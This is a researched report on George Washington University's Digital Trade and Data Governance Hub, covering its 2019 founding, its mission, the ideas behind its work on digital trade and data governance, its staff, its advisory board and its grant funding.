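# The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University: founding, mission, people and funding

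## What the Hub is and how it began in 2019

The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub is a small research and education programme at George Washington University's Elliott School of International Affairs, in Washington, D.C. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor who studies international trade, started it in 2019 and directs it. The Hub studies how governments set rules for data, and it teaches the subject to officials, journalists and the public. Much of its recent work concerns AI.

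The Hub has a modest standing within the school. *Research at Elliott*, from the Elliott School of International Affairs' annual report for 2022–23, describes ten research institutes but mentions the Hub only at the end of the list, as one of Aaronson's titles. One of the ten, the Institute for International Economic Policy, had sixty faculty affiliates and held 85 events that year. It also co-sponsored several of the Hub's first events. George Washington University's *Centers and Institutes*, a web page on public interest technology, does include the Hub, but under a heading that also covers "programs and teams".

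### Digital trade, data governance and three types of data

For a public event in October 2019, the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub defined digital trade as goods and services delivered via the internet. Examples include a film streamed from a foreign company and accounting software rented from a supplier abroad. Such trade depends on data moving between countries, and governments may allow, condition or restrict these cross-border data flows. One common restriction is data localisation, which requires companies to store data inside the country. The Hub named India among the growing markets whose policies inhibited digital trade in ways like this.

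Data governance is the wider term, covering the laws, strategies, institutions and practices by which governments, and to a lesser extent companies, control, share and protect data. It includes privacy statutes and a statistics office's policy on who may download its tables.

The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub sorts data into three main types on its home page. Personal data, such as birthdates, is about individuals. Proprietary data, such as payrolls, is confidential business data. Public data, such as census results, is in the public domain. The page also lists kinds of data that fit these types less neatly, including satellite data and "supposedly anonymized" personal data.

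A bus app combines public, personal and proprietary data. The timetable is public if the transit agency publishes it, and the rider's location is personal. The delay forecasts that the app's maker works out from thousands of phones and keeps to itself are proprietary. Claire Melamed, who led the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, used a bus app as an example at a conference that the Hub co-organised in January 2020. According to *Digital Self-Empowerment, not Digital Colonialism* (2020), a report on the conference by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, another of its organisers, Melamed pointed out that an app that shows people when the bus is coming also reveals where they are, and that a government with access to that location data could send a police car for them.

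This mixing is a big reason data is hard to govern. A privacy law may cover the rider's location, trade-secret law may cover the forecast, and an open-data policy may cover the timetable. But the app uses all three kinds of data at once and may run on a server in another country. The Hub complains that outsiders know little about what data firms collect, how firms use or sell it, or how they combine the different types.

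### Trade talks without settled rules

When the Hub began, governments had only just started to negotiate global rules for digital trade. In December 2017, 71 countries agreed to start discussing such rules at a World Trade Organization (WTO) ministerial meeting in Buenos Aires, according to the business association USCIB's *Washington Update*. In 2019 a group of WTO members agreed to negotiate on e-commerce. The Hub counted 74 members in the group, rising to 86 by December 2020, while the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (2019), a network of European and American consumer organisations, counted 76 in a March 2019 draft programme, including the United States and the EU. Negotiators held their first round in May 2019 and met again from 18 to 20 June.

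The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Trade* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress, also listed the lack of common rules among the new problems for trade policy. In May, the Service's *Digital Trade and U.S. Trade Policy* (2019) reported that the digital economy made up 6.9 percent of US gross domestic product in 2017 and that digital trade was growing faster than traditional trade. It also described a role for Congress in overseeing the agencies that regulate cross-border data flows and in writing legislation.

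In June 2019, the Hub said that the United States belonged to no trade agreement with "binding and explicit rules governing digital trade" and risked falling behind Canada, Japan and the EU, which were making their own agreements. The Trump administration had withdrawn from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and the replacement for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had not yet taken effect.

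### Three events in June 2019

The earliest event on the Hub's list is a half-day forum on the need for privacy law in the United States, held at the Elliott School on 5 June 2019. By then, more than 100 nations had comprehensive data protection laws, but the United States did not. According to the programme in the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue's *Privacy and Digital Rights for All* (2019), the forum opened with short talks on digital life, followed by a conversation with Representative Jan Schakowsky, who chaired the House subcommittee on consumer protection. The audience then debated what rights a federal law should guarantee and how to enforce it.

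It is doubtful that this was a Hub event, since the programme does not mention the Hub. The consumer group Public Citizen's *June 5 Forum on Digital Privacy and Data Protections* lists the co-sponsors as Public Citizen, the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue and the university's Institute for International Economic Policy. Aaronson was among the listed participants. The forum was probably a forerunner that the Hub counts as its own.

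The evidence is much firmer for 20 June. The Hub's invitation, *What's New in Digital Trade?*, announced a lunchtime panel in the Russell Senate Office Building on the direction of US digital trade policy. It used the Hub's full name and listed Aaronson as director. Two technology trade groups, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Internet Association, co-hosted the panel. Senator Ron Wyden gave remarks, and the advertised panellists came from Microsoft, the US International Trade Commission and the staff of the Senate Finance Committee.

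Broadband Breakfast's *Despite Setbacks to Global Trading Relationships, Digital Trade Presents a Bright Spot* (2019), a trade-press report from the next day, confirms that the session took place. It reports that Wyden wanted the digital provisions in the revised NAFTA to become the model for later agreements. Jayme White, of the Finance Committee staff, was more cautious, saying that multilateral talks "can easily get stuck" because the American approach to data differed from those of China and the EU. Serge Shikher, of the trade commission, was not certain that data would keep flowing among the three North American countries. The reporter seems to have taken "Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub" for the name of the event, which suggests that the name was still new.

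The Hub held an invitation-only brown-bag seminar five days later, on 25 June. Its list describes the seminar as "the first by the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub" and credits Aaronson with starting the Hub. A second seminar, on smart manufacturing and trade, followed on 27 June. "First" must refer to the seminars, since the Hub had already put its name to the Senate panel. The 25 June entry is in the future tense, so someone probably wrote it before the event, which makes it better evidence than a later recollection. The Hub was therefore operating under its present name by 20 June 2019, but its exact founding day is harder to establish.

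### The 2008 date and the question of a co-founder

Biographies of Aaronson agree with the event list. *Susan Ariel Aaronson*, from the Balsillie School, a Canadian school of international affairs, dates the Hub's founding to 2019. *Susan Aaronson*, from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank, describes the Hub as teaching "since 2019". However, Aaronson (2025), in a CV, lists the current post as director of the Hub at George Washington University "since 2008".

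The 2008 date most likely reflects roughly when Aaronson began working at the university. The CV gives no starting year for the research professorship, but its list of grants from university bodies begins in 2008, with work on business in conflict zones. A grant "for the Hub" appears only around 2020. Aaronson also presented undated slides to the US International Trade Commission as director of a "Digital Protectionism Project". The slides don't mention the Hub, which would be odd if it had existed for a decade. The Org's *Susan Aaronson*, an online career profile, gives August 2007 as the start of both the professorship and the directorship. The profile is weak evidence, but it shows how easily the two dates can be confused. No event or publication places the Hub before 2019, so this report uses that date.

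Credit for the founding is less tidy. Most pages name Aaronson alone. The Hub's home page has "Founder & Director", as does the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Susan Ariel Aaronson*, from another part of the university. The current faculty biography, George Washington University's *Susan Ariel Aaronson*, uses the phrase "conceived of and directs". But a George Washington University blog post, apparently from early 2022, attributes the Hub's creation to "Dr. Aaronson and Thomas Struett". Struett was Aaronson's co-author on a 2020 paper about the history of public communications on e-commerce. TRAILS's *Susan Ariel Aaronson* has "co-founder and director", without naming the other founder. (TRAILS is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, a US government-funded, multi-university institute in which Aaronson is a co-principal investigator.)

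Nearly all these accounts can be true at once, since one person can conceive of a programme that two people set up. The 2019 entry, written closest to the founding, supports Aaronson as the originator, and nobody disputes that. Struett probably helped build the Hub, since the university's own blog credits them both, but neither page that gives joint credit explains what Struett did.

### What the Hub set out to do

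The Hub's mission has broadened since it began. In the entry for 25 June 2019, its purpose was to educate "both policy makers and journalists" on digital trade and data governance. In the current faculty biography, the Hub educates "policy makers, the press and the public" about "data governance and ...", which adds the public and omits digital trade. The undated biography from the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics appears to have an intermediate version, in which data governance issues run "from digital trade to public data governance". George Washington University's calendar page, *Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub*, still names both subjects but now puts data governance first.

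The first wording also left out research, which is included in the fuller, undated statement on the "What we do" page. There, the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub says it will build understanding through dialogue, education and "evidence-based research", act as a resource for the public and press, and connect people with experts. According to the page, it offers seminars and briefings to officials and reporters on request. It also provides free events and online resources for the public. Its directory, the Digital Scholars Network, lists experts on data governance. The Hub publishes its research as papers, many of them through the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), the Canadian think tank where Aaronson is a senior fellow.

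The Hub was running public events before its mission statement mentioned them. On 31 October 2019 it helped run an introductory session at the Elliott School that was open to everyone. The Institute for International Economic Policy's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Digital Trade* was meant to cover why trade agreements deal with data, what the barriers are, and how the rules might affect matters such as the gig economy and national security. The panel included Microsoft and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, as well as Public Citizen, which campaigns for consumers. The Hub's list of partners, *Collaborators*, also includes both industry associations and consumer groups, along with Wyden's office and the WTO, but it does not distinguish lasting partnerships from single shared events.

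The January 2020 conference was more ambitious. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Data as a Development Issue* describes a free, day-long programme on whether poorer countries could gain from the data economy and what rules they would need. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that co-sponsored the event, confirms the Hub's role in its own notice, also titled *Data as a Development Issue*. Shanta Devarajan, formerly of the World Bank, thought the data revolution could be the biggest innovation ever in development. Other speakers had doubts, the Heinrich Böll Foundation reported. The Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola warned of "digital colonialism", in which governments and companies turn people's data into a commodity and technology suppresses citizens instead of empowering them. Vivien Foster, a World Bank economist, asked what the data economy could offer a subsistence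 farmer in Nigeria who barters and may leave no data trail. Participants disagreed more about the remedy than about the dangers. Their proposals ranged from "data stewards", who would audit data sharing between companies and the state, to a new social contract.

The events moved online at the end of March 2020. The Hub lists ten webinars between 30 March and 16 July. In the first, Victor do Prado, a WTO official, explained the state of the e-commerce talks. Later ones covered data in smart cities, women's experience of the web, and data protection in Brazil and China. For the 16 April session on data and national security, George Washington University's *According to Shakespeare, "Every Cloud Engenders Not a Storm"* allotted each of the three speakers seven minutes before audience questions.

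On 18 December 2020, the Hub held a webinar on whether the WTO was the right place to govern cross-border data flows, given that companies do not always trade the data they move and many governments do not yet know how to regulate different types of data. The announcement raised the possibility of a separate international regime built around those types, perhaps with an "International Data Standards Board".

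## The ideas it took from trade scholarship and from CIGI

Aaronson was considering whether a trade body should govern data, the subject of the December 2020 webinar, before the Hub existed. Aaronson's CV lists a 1993 doctorate in economic and business history from Johns Hopkins University and three later university-press books on the politics of trade. *Trade and the American Dream* (1996) is a social history of US trade policy after the Second World War. *Taking Trade to the Streets* (2001) is about public efforts to shape globalisation, and *Trade Imbalance* (2007), written with Jamie Zimmerman, is about the place of human rights in trade policymaking.

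This work began to cover the internet in the early 2010s, when the MacArthur Foundation funded research on trade and internet freedom. A 2012 working paper was titled *Can Trade Policy Set Information Free?* Aaronson answered that question in the title of a 2015 journal article, *Why Trade Agreements are not Setting Information Free*. So Aaronson was treating rules about information as trade rules several years before the Hub did.

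The interest in whom policymakers listen to also carried over into the 2020 paper with Struett and *Building trust in digital trade will require a rethink of trade policy-making* (Aaronson 2023), which reuses parts of a CIGI paper, *Listening to Users*. Aaronson had also long taught beginners. She wrote a primer on trade for high schools in 1995 and one for adults in 1996, and was later a monthly commentator on public radio. The Hub's introductory session on digital trade in October 2019 had much the same aim.

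These continuities are inferences from dates and subjects. The author's note to Aaronson's *Data Is Different*, a CIGI paper from November 2018, provides firmer evidence. According to the note, Aaronson was "creating a digital trade hub" to educate policymakers and was also running a Hewlett-funded project on barriers to cross-border data flows. The plan for the Hub therefore existed at least seven months before its first public events.

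### Digital protectionism

A tariff on steel is easy to recognise as protection because it taxes only foreign steel. Digital protectionism, meaning restrictions on data or digital services that favour domestic firms, is harder to recognise because the same restriction may also protect privacy or security. *Costs of Data Protectionism*, a chapter in a scholarly book, traces the argument over such restrictions back to at least the 1980s.

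Aaronson doubted early on that the term "digital protectionism" had a clear meaning. In a March 2016 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Digital Protectionism*, Aaronson noted that US officials had complained about Canadian rules that kept American firms from bidding to supply government cloud servers, even though the United States limited its own cloud procurement on national security grounds. Aaronson wrote that, to some observers, Washington seemed to apply the term to any policy that reduced American market share abroad, whether or not that was the aim. Two months later Aaronson debated ITIF president Rob Atkinson on when governments may justifiably limit data flows, at an event described in ITIF's *Restricting Data Flows* (2016).

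Aaronson (2018), in *What Are We Talking about When We Talk about Digital Protectionism*, examined the problem through process tracing, a method of reconstructing how a policy developed step by step. The article gives several reasons why international rules will be hard to write:

- Information is intangible and highly tradable, and some of it is a public good, so restricting it differs from restricting goods.
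- Governments share no norms or definitions on which to build.
- The United States, the EU and Canada all call other countries' policies protectionist, but their own conduct sometimes looks hypocritical.
- China has allegedly censored information beyond its borders by flooding foreign websites with requests, and WTO members had yet to discuss the matter.

Aaronson's slides for the US International Trade Commission show how the American definition grew. In 2014 the commission's examples of barriers were censorship, filtering, localisation and privacy regulations. By March 2017 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade deals, also counted "other restrictive technology requirements". According to Aaronson, no other country had an official definition.

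Suppose a country requires hospitals to keep patients' records on servers inside its borders. Foreign cloud companies must then build a data centre there or lose the hospitals' business, and local hosting firms gain. The rule is a barrier under the commission's 2014 wording because it is a localisation measure. It is also a barrier under the market-share reading, because intent doesn't matter under that reading.

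The answer is less certain under the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), the successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership. It bars governments from requiring companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business, but it allows exceptions for privacy if the government chooses the least trade-distorting means. The dispute would depend on whether a measure such as encryption could protect the records equally well abroad. The health ministry might reply that a foreign court could order the cloud company to hand them over, and that encryption helps only if the hospital keeps the keys. The EU's 2018 template for trade deals also bans localisation, but it protects the EU's privacy rules from challenge. Under a similar clause, much could depend on whether the ministry had presented its rule as localisation or as data protection.

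ITIF (2021) would probably side against the ministry. It calls the privacy and cybersecurity concerns behind such rules "misguided" and says some policymakers, especially in Europe and India, openly call for localisation as part of digital protectionism. Those cases are easy to classify, but *The Rise of Digital Protectionism* (Theodorakis and Tzeferakou, 2025) also lists "stringent privacy provisions" among protectionist measures, which could cover a rule that let the records leave the country under strict conditions.

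Aaronson's scepticism is well founded in the case of the hospital rule, which favours local firms in practice but may still have an honest purpose. Even if everyone agreed on the label, there would be no agreed remedy. According to the slides, neither the United States nor the EU had a way to work out who had been harmed, how much, or what compensation they should get.

### The argument of *Data Is Different*

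*Data Is Different* covers a more basic subject, the nature of data. Aaronson first distinguishes e-commerce, in which online delivery accompanies a transaction, from digital trade, which also includes newer data-based services such as the fitness network Strava. Governments had begun to develop rules for e-commerce, but it was unclear how to do the same for data.

The paper then gives six ways in which cross-border data flows differ from ordinary trade:

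1. Many services depend on data flows, and the supplier and customer need not be in the same place.
2. The same data can cross borders repeatedly in an instant, as when millions of people download a Beyoncé song. Officials then struggle to say what is an import and whose law applies.
3. Many types of data are public goods, which governments should provide and regulate. Restricting them reduces access to information and can slow growth.
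4. Data travels over a shared internet, and firms, users and governments don't have equal responsibility for its stability.
5. Much of the data is personal, and the people it describes don't control it.
6. Many flows involve no sale. Of the US Commerce Department's four types, only one consists of dealings between buyers and sellers at a market price. The others are non-commercial traffic, unpriced transfers within or between related businesses, and free services such as email and search.

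Some of these points are stronger than others. Trade in services has long included suppliers that never meet their customers, such as foreign call centres. Personal data and unpriced flows are harder to fit in, because trade rules written for buyers and sellers have no obvious place for someone whose data moves without a sale. Aaronson concedes, though, that no reliable statistics show how much of the data crossing borders is personal.

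The list also contains a tension, because most restrictions are wasteful if data is a public good, but some flows should stop if people are to control data about themselves. Aaronson wants both openness and control, though later work sometimes leans towards openness. In *Data is disruptive* (2021), Aaronson warned that countries that insist their data is "sovereign" put its wider benefits at risk, because large datasets are most useful when people share and combine them.

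The second half of the argument is that trade agreements governed data flows poorly. The WTO's services agreement predates the web and has no explicit provisions on data flows. Governments had turned to smaller deals instead, but by 2018 only the CPTPP and the USMCA, the revised NAFTA, had binding language encouraging such flows. A WTO secretariat study found 75 trade-agreement chapters on e-commerce, with differing aims and definitions, and only 44 covered personal data protection. The United States, the EU and China each took a different approach, so a country like Canada that wanted to trade with all of them faced extra compliance costs. The exceptions to trade rules were vague, and few disputes had clarified them. No agreement on data flows treated internet shutdowns as a trade barrier, although India alone had 54 in 2017.

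Poorer countries were in the weakest position. Zimbabwe agreed to send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a Chinese start-up that wanted more varied faces to train its recognition system. The government said the deal would improve public safety, but it could also use the system to watch its citizens. Aaronson saw this as a reason for countries to debate a data strategy before making such deals.

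Aaronson proposes five steps to supplement trade rules. First, each country would write a plan for its public and personal data, covering who owns it, who controls it and who may profit from it. Participants at an international meeting would then look for ways to make national privacy regimes work together, and ordinary users could suggest ideas on a website. The remaining steps are closer to conventional trade diplomacy. Governments would clarify the exceptions, agree which practices to ban, and limit how countries may retaliate. Two of the five steps would take place at the WTO, so the paper argues more for better preparation than against trade agreements.

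One model for the Hub's international work is the International Labour Organization, which countries set up when they feared a race to the bottom on working conditions. Aaronson thinks internet users may demand something similar for data. The comparison helps explain why the Hub suggested a separate data regime in December 2020.

Aaronson reused the argument widely. *Data is different, and that’s why the world needs a new approach* (2019) is the journal version, which expands several sections. *Data Is Different, So Policymakers Should Pay Close Attention to Its Governance* adapts it as a book chapter, and *It is time for a broad debate over data* is a short version for newspaper readers.

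### Free-flow rules and the US reversal of 2023

Others were much surer about whether trade deals should contain binding rules on data flows. ITIF's *Understanding Digital Trade* (2019) argues that data should move almost seamlessly across borders. It says that countries may update their laws for new technology but shouldn't use them for protectionism, and that trade rules have been too slow to stop countries that do.

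Many consumer, labour and privacy groups think such rules mainly protect technology firms. A civil society letter from Article 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, says large digital companies originally asked for the rules. A letter from Pax Christi USA (2024), a Catholic peace group, says the proposed rules would give firms "nearly absolute control of our personal data" and ban government policies that protect privacy.

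The CPTPP and the USMCA, which Aaronson examined in 2018, both require members to have some form of online privacy protection and allow exceptions for privacy, so "ban" is too strong a word for them. But because the exceptions are vague, a legislature can't be sure that a new law would survive a challenge.

The US government gave a similar reason when it changed its position. At talks in Geneva on 25 October 2023, USTR withdrew support for its own proposals on data flows, localisation and source code, according to *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* dates the decision to 29 October, which must be wrong, because Murphy (2023), of the US Chamber of Commerce, had attacked it on the 27th.

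The proposals dated from 2019, under the Trump administration, Lawder reported for Reuters in *US drops digital trade demands at WTO to allow tech regulation*. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, the United States also stopped supporting a ban on discrimination against foreign digital products. USTR said it wanted "enough policy space" for domestic debates about regulation, in a statement quoted by CEPR, a Washington think tank critical of the proposals.

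Murphy predicted that the harm to American companies and workers would be "swift and painful". SIIA, a software industry association, replied that trade rules do not limit the government's ability to regulate American companies. That is true in that no trade body can repeal an American law. But trade rules let other countries take compensatory measures against a law that distorts trade, and that threat could influence what Congress passes.

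On the other side, Citizens Trade Campaign's *USTR Tai Praised for Defending Privacy, Workers, Civil Rights in Digital Trade* (2024) lists unions, churches and privacy groups that praised U.S. Trade Representative Katherine Tai. Public Citizen (2024), which joined the Hub's introductory panel in 2019, also welcomed the withdrawal.

Aaronson called the decision a mistake in a *Fortune* commentary that the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub posted on 13 December 2023 and TRAILS republished in full. Aaronson argued that the United States had supported the free flow of information since a Clinton administration framework in 1997, and that dropping this support would confuse allies and damage American credibility. Aaronson also thought the decision made little sense for a country that leads the data economy. American AI companies, for example, need more and better data than they can scrape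 from the web, and Aaronson thought they would get it only if many nations agreed to free-flow rules at the WTO.

This conflicts less with *Data Is Different* than it first appears to. The 2018 paper called on WTO members to clarify the rules on data flows, and the United States gave up much of its influence over those rules by withdrawing. On the main point in dispute, Aaronson says in the commentary that America can regulate big technology firms without disrupting data flows, but she doesn't test that claim against any particular law or discuss the exceptions. She also says little about people's control over their own data, which was central to the 2018 paper.

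### What CIGI gave the Hub

CIGI is based in Waterloo, Ontario, and describes itself as non-partisan. Its founder is Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry. In 2018 CIGI named Balsillie and the governments of Canada and Ontario as its supporters.

Aaronson was a senior fellow at CIGI by November 2018, before the Hub opened, according to the author's note in *Data Is Different*. Aaronson's CV gives no starting date for the fellowship, but it lists a January 2016 brief for the Global Commission on Internet Governance, published by CIGI.

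CIGI most clearly helped the Hub by publishing its work. Aaronson's CV lists fourteen working papers that CIGI published after the Hub's launch, including later ones on AI, and only one other title from the same period, a piece for the OECD's AI site.

In October 2019, CIGI also joined the Hub and the Institute for International Economic Policy in sponsoring the launch of *Schism*, a book about China, America and the trading system by the CIGI fellow Paul Blustein. When the Hub's seminars went online, the Hub listed the CIGI fellow Bianca Wylie as a speaker on smart cities and CIGI's managing director, Aaron Shull, as moderator of the session on data and national security. CIGI had published Aaronson's paper on that subject, *Data Is Dangerous*, the day before the session.

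Patrick Leblond, a University of Ottawa professor and CIGI senior fellow, contributed more to the Hub's ideas. He and Aaronson wrote a 2018 article on the world's division into American, European and Chinese "data realms", an idea that *Data Is Different* repeats. In September 2019 they proposed a "single data area" among a group of countries as a way out of Canada's dilemma. In July 2020 Leblond also spoke at a Hub webinar on new digital trade agreements.

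Canada was a useful comparison for an American programme because it has to adapt to rules that larger economies set. Aaronson wrote for CIGI on the NAFTA renegotiation, and *Data Is Dangerous* compares how the United States, Canada and Germany see the risks of large data collections. *Data Is Different* suggests that Canada convene an international meeting on national data plans.

CIGI's influence on the Hub's thinking is harder to judge. Aaronson's interest in trade and the internet predates the first CIGI publication on the CV by several years, so CIGI can't be its source. The best evidence of influence is in a paper proposing national data plans. In it, Aaronson cites an essay on Canada's national data strategy by the law professor Teresa Scassa, from a CIGI collection, and uses CIGI's estimate that only two countries had such plans. The paper's appendix compares countries by their data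 protection laws and their plans for open data, big data and AI. The appendix looks like an early version of the Global Data Governance Mapping Project, the Hub's later comparison of how governments govern data, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove that one grew out of the other.

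## Who works at the Hub and who has paid for it

Few people work at the Hub. An undated staff list has three names, Aaronson, Thomas Struett and Adam Zable, plus two visiting scholars. By early 2026 the Hub's home page listed only Aaronson and Michael D. Moreno. Aaronson also directs George Washington University's Institute for International Science and Technology Policy, according to the university's current biography.

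### Struett, Zable and Moreno

All three colleagues became Aaronson's co-authors, starting with Struett in 2020. The Hub's staff list credits Struett as "Co-Founder and Associate Director". American University's *Thomas Struett* describes Struett as a doctoral student in communication there and, at the same time, the Hub's research director. Struett's research covered internet governance and "folk theories of algorithms", meaning ordinary users' explanations of what an algorithm is doing.

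Zable, the director of emerging technology, led the development of the mapping project, according to *Adam Zable*, a biography from the Datasphere Initiative, a data governance organisation. Zable also organised conferences on generative AI and on extended reality (XR, which covers virtual and augmented reality), moderated webinars, and wrote papers with Aaronson on public participation in national AI strategies and on Canada's XR industry. Zable later became a Datasphere fellow, studying "regulatory sandboxes", in which regulators let organisations try new uses of data under supervision. The fellowship biography still gives the Hub title but says Zable lives in Freiburg, Germany, so any work for the Hub by then was presumably remote.

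Aaronson, Struett and Zable describe the mapping project's methods in *DataGovHub Paradigm for a Comprehensive Approach to Data Governance*. In 2020 the team used a questionnaire to review the data laws of 51 countries and the EU. The next year it drew up 26 indicators, such as a right to move one's data from one company to another. A country scored 1 if it had the indicator in full and 0 if it did not. The researchers searched the web in each country's official language, using free translation services, and several reviewers checked the evidence for every indicator. The team lacked the expertise to cover China and Latin America, so it hired two outside experts.

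That makes 1,352 yes-or-no judgements, and the team planned to revise them every six months. For example, when the report came out, Bangladesh had no data protection law that met the criteria, but its government had just issued a draft. Someone at the Hub would have to keep checking whether the draft had passed.

Moreno's title is AI and Data Governance Research Associate. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared how Australia, Colombia and the United States consulted the public on AI. They listed the people and organisations that had commented and sorted them into groups such as firms, charities and individuals. The total was 846, excluding Australia's unpublished submissions. The paper credits Moreno with the charts and the tables of respondents. George Washington University promoted the work to journalists in *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked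 By Policymakers* (2025), which named Moreno first. Aaronson and Moreno have also written about chatbot companies, and they published another paper on public consultation in May 2026.

It is unclear how much GW's own students have contributed. Struett's and Zable's biographies mention no GW degree (Zable studied at Binghamton University, as Aaronson did, and in Erfurt, Germany), and the home page doesn't say where Moreno studied. Neither the staff list nor the home page names any student assistants. Students may have helped without being listed, but the Hub's job adverts were for employees.

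The Hub's job adverts also show what the office work involves. In *job at Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub*, an undated message to a mailing list, Aaronson asked for help finding someone to market the Hub's free training to US policymakers. That person would also seek funders, manage budgets, write reports for donors, approve payroll and arrange catering. In June 2024 the Hub's *Research Associate* advert offered about $54,000 to $75,000 for someone with a master's degree and a year's experience. Research would make up 70 percent of the job, and events, outreach and the website the rest.

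In mid-2026, the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub advertised for a *Research Associate, AI and Data Governance*, with much the same mix of duties plus helping Aaronson with grant proposals. The job title is almost identical to Moreno's, so the Hub was either replacing Moreno or hiring a second researcher, but it isn't clear from the advert which.

### The advisory board

The Hub's advisory board has 14 members. Ten are mainly academics, many in law or economics, including Anupam Chander of Georgetown, Richard Baldwin of the Graduate Institute in Geneva and Henry Gao of Singapore Management University. The other four are a CIGI senior fellow, a director at a non-profit network, a vice president of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and Gus Rossi, a principal at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation started by eBay's founder.

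Many of the board's members had already worked with Aaronson. Patrick Leblond had been her co-author since 2018. Mira Burri edited the Cambridge University Press book that includes Aaronson's chapter on why data is different, and Chander, Gao and Leblond also contributed to it. Carolina Aguerre, an Argentine scholar who is a board member and one of the Hub's two visiting scholars, co-edited another book that includes a chapter by Aaronson. A board like this can give expert advice and useful introductions, but it is not an outside check on the director.

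In January 2022 GW's student newspaper, The GW Hatchet, covered the mapping project in *Elliott School researchers updating international data governance map*. One of the two experts who praised the project, Angie Raymond, ran a data governance programme at Indiana University's Ostrom Workshop. Raymond is on the Hub's board, and Aaronson's CV lists an affiliation with the same workshop. The story mentions neither connection. The board's page is undated, however, so Raymond may have joined after the story ran.

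### The grants

Most public information about the Hub's funding comes from Aaronson's CV of July 2025. The CV lists dates, funders and amounts in separate columns that don't line up neatly, so matching them takes some care. Hewlett is the twelfth funder from the top, and the twelfth amount is $66,500. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *George Washington University*, confirms that amount, so the eleven amounts above it are probably in the right order too. The years are less reliable, since the CV lists the grant under 2019 but Hewlett awarded it on 16 February 2018, for twelve months.

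Only the CV gives the other amounts, though other pages confirm several of the funders. The Hub's *Global Data Governance Mapping* (2021) lists three funders for the first mapping report: the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, through a research initiative at Tufts University; GW's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics (IDDP); and GW's international business centre, CIBER. Some of that support may have come indirectly from the Knight Foundation, since IDDP began with $5 million from Knight, according to the institute's *Partners & Funders* page. Aaronson's current GW biography lists Ford and Minderoo, an Australian philanthropy, as funders of the Hub's research.

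The largest grant is one of the hardest to check. The CV lists three years of funding for the Hub, apparently $700,000, from CIBER and the "Koch Foundation", presumably the Charles Koch Foundation. The foundation says it publishes the agreements for all its major multi-year grants to universities, but its *Major Grant Agreements* list does not include GW. The list doesn't define "major", and Koch's share could be well below $700,000 because the CV gives a single sum for both funders.

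The TRAILS entry is also ambiguous, because its $200,000 could be a yearly amount or a total. The entry adds "Aaronson share of $5 million each year". The University of Maryland College of Information's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* page lists the whole award as $20 million over five years, an average of $4 million a year, and names Aaronson as one of the investigators. The $200,000 is more likely a yearly share, because spread over five years it would come to $40,000 a year, less than the lowest salary in the 2024 advert for a post supporting TRAILS work.

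The table includes Aaronson's other grants from the same period, because it would be easy to mistake them for the Hub's.

| Year | Funder | Purpose | Amount | Money for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hewlett Foundation | Digital Protectionism Project | $66,500 | Aaronson's research, before the Hub | Hewlett Foundation |
| 2019 | Brazil Institute, Economic Research Institute Asia (ERIA) and CIBER | Digital protectionism | $66,500, possibly a copying slip | Aaronson's research | Aaronson's CV |
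| 2019 | Indiana University and ERIA | AI and smart manufacturing | $11,000 | Aaronson's research | Aaronson's CV |
| 2020 | Koch Foundation and CIBER | Three years "for the Hub" | $700,000 | The Hub | Aaronson's CV |
| 2020 | Foreign Policy Association | AI and international affairs | $4,000 | Aaronson's research | Aaronson's CV |
| 2021 | Mastercard/Tufts and IDDP | Mapping project | $150,000 | The Hub | Aaronson's CV; funders also in the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's 2021 notice |
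| 2021 | CIBER | Mapping project | $18,000 | The Hub | Aaronson's CV; funder also in the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's 2021 notice |
| 2022 | Hinrich Foundation | Data sovereignty | $7,500 | Aaronson's research | Aaronson's CV |
| 2023 | Ford, "New Project Ventures" and Minderoo | Mapping project | $175,000 | The Hub | Aaronson's CV; Ford and Minderoo also named by George Washington University |
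| 2023 | Minderoo | Webinars on AI and data governance | $50,000 | The Hub | Aaronson's CV |
| 2023 | Omidyar and Bertelsmann | Generative AI conference | $42,000 | The Hub | Aaronson's CV |
| 2023–28 | US government, through TRAILS | Research on AI and data governance | $200,000, probably a year | Aaronson's TRAILS research, including Hub staff | Aaronson's CV; award and role confirmed by the University of Maryland College of Information |
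| 2024 | Balsillie School | Visiting scholarship | $14,000 | Aaronson | Aaronson's CV |

Without TRAILS, the Hub's grants add up to $1,135,000, about 60 percent of it from Koch and CIBER. Whether a grant supported the Hub or Aaronson's own research is sometimes a matter of judgement. For instance, the small Indiana University grant may have helped pay for the Hub's June 2019 seminar on smart manufacturing.

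Aaronson had raised money for decades before that, mostly for subjects with little connection to data. Older grants on the CV include $800,000 from the US State Department for work on corporate responsibility in China, and an Army Research Office project on repression and civil conflict. The biography in the Cambridge book also lists the governments of Canada and the Netherlands, the World Bank, Ford Motor and Levi Strauss as past funders. None of this money was for the Hub, although the experience of raising it must have helped.

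### Living on project grants

In January 2022, Aaronson told The GW Hatchet, "We are doing okay, but fundraising for this kind of thing is hard." Recent grants were about to pay for 19 more countries, for a total of 70, and the team was considering adding eight indicators. With 34 indicators for 70 countries, the team would have 2,380 judgements to make and keep up to date, about three-quarters more than before.

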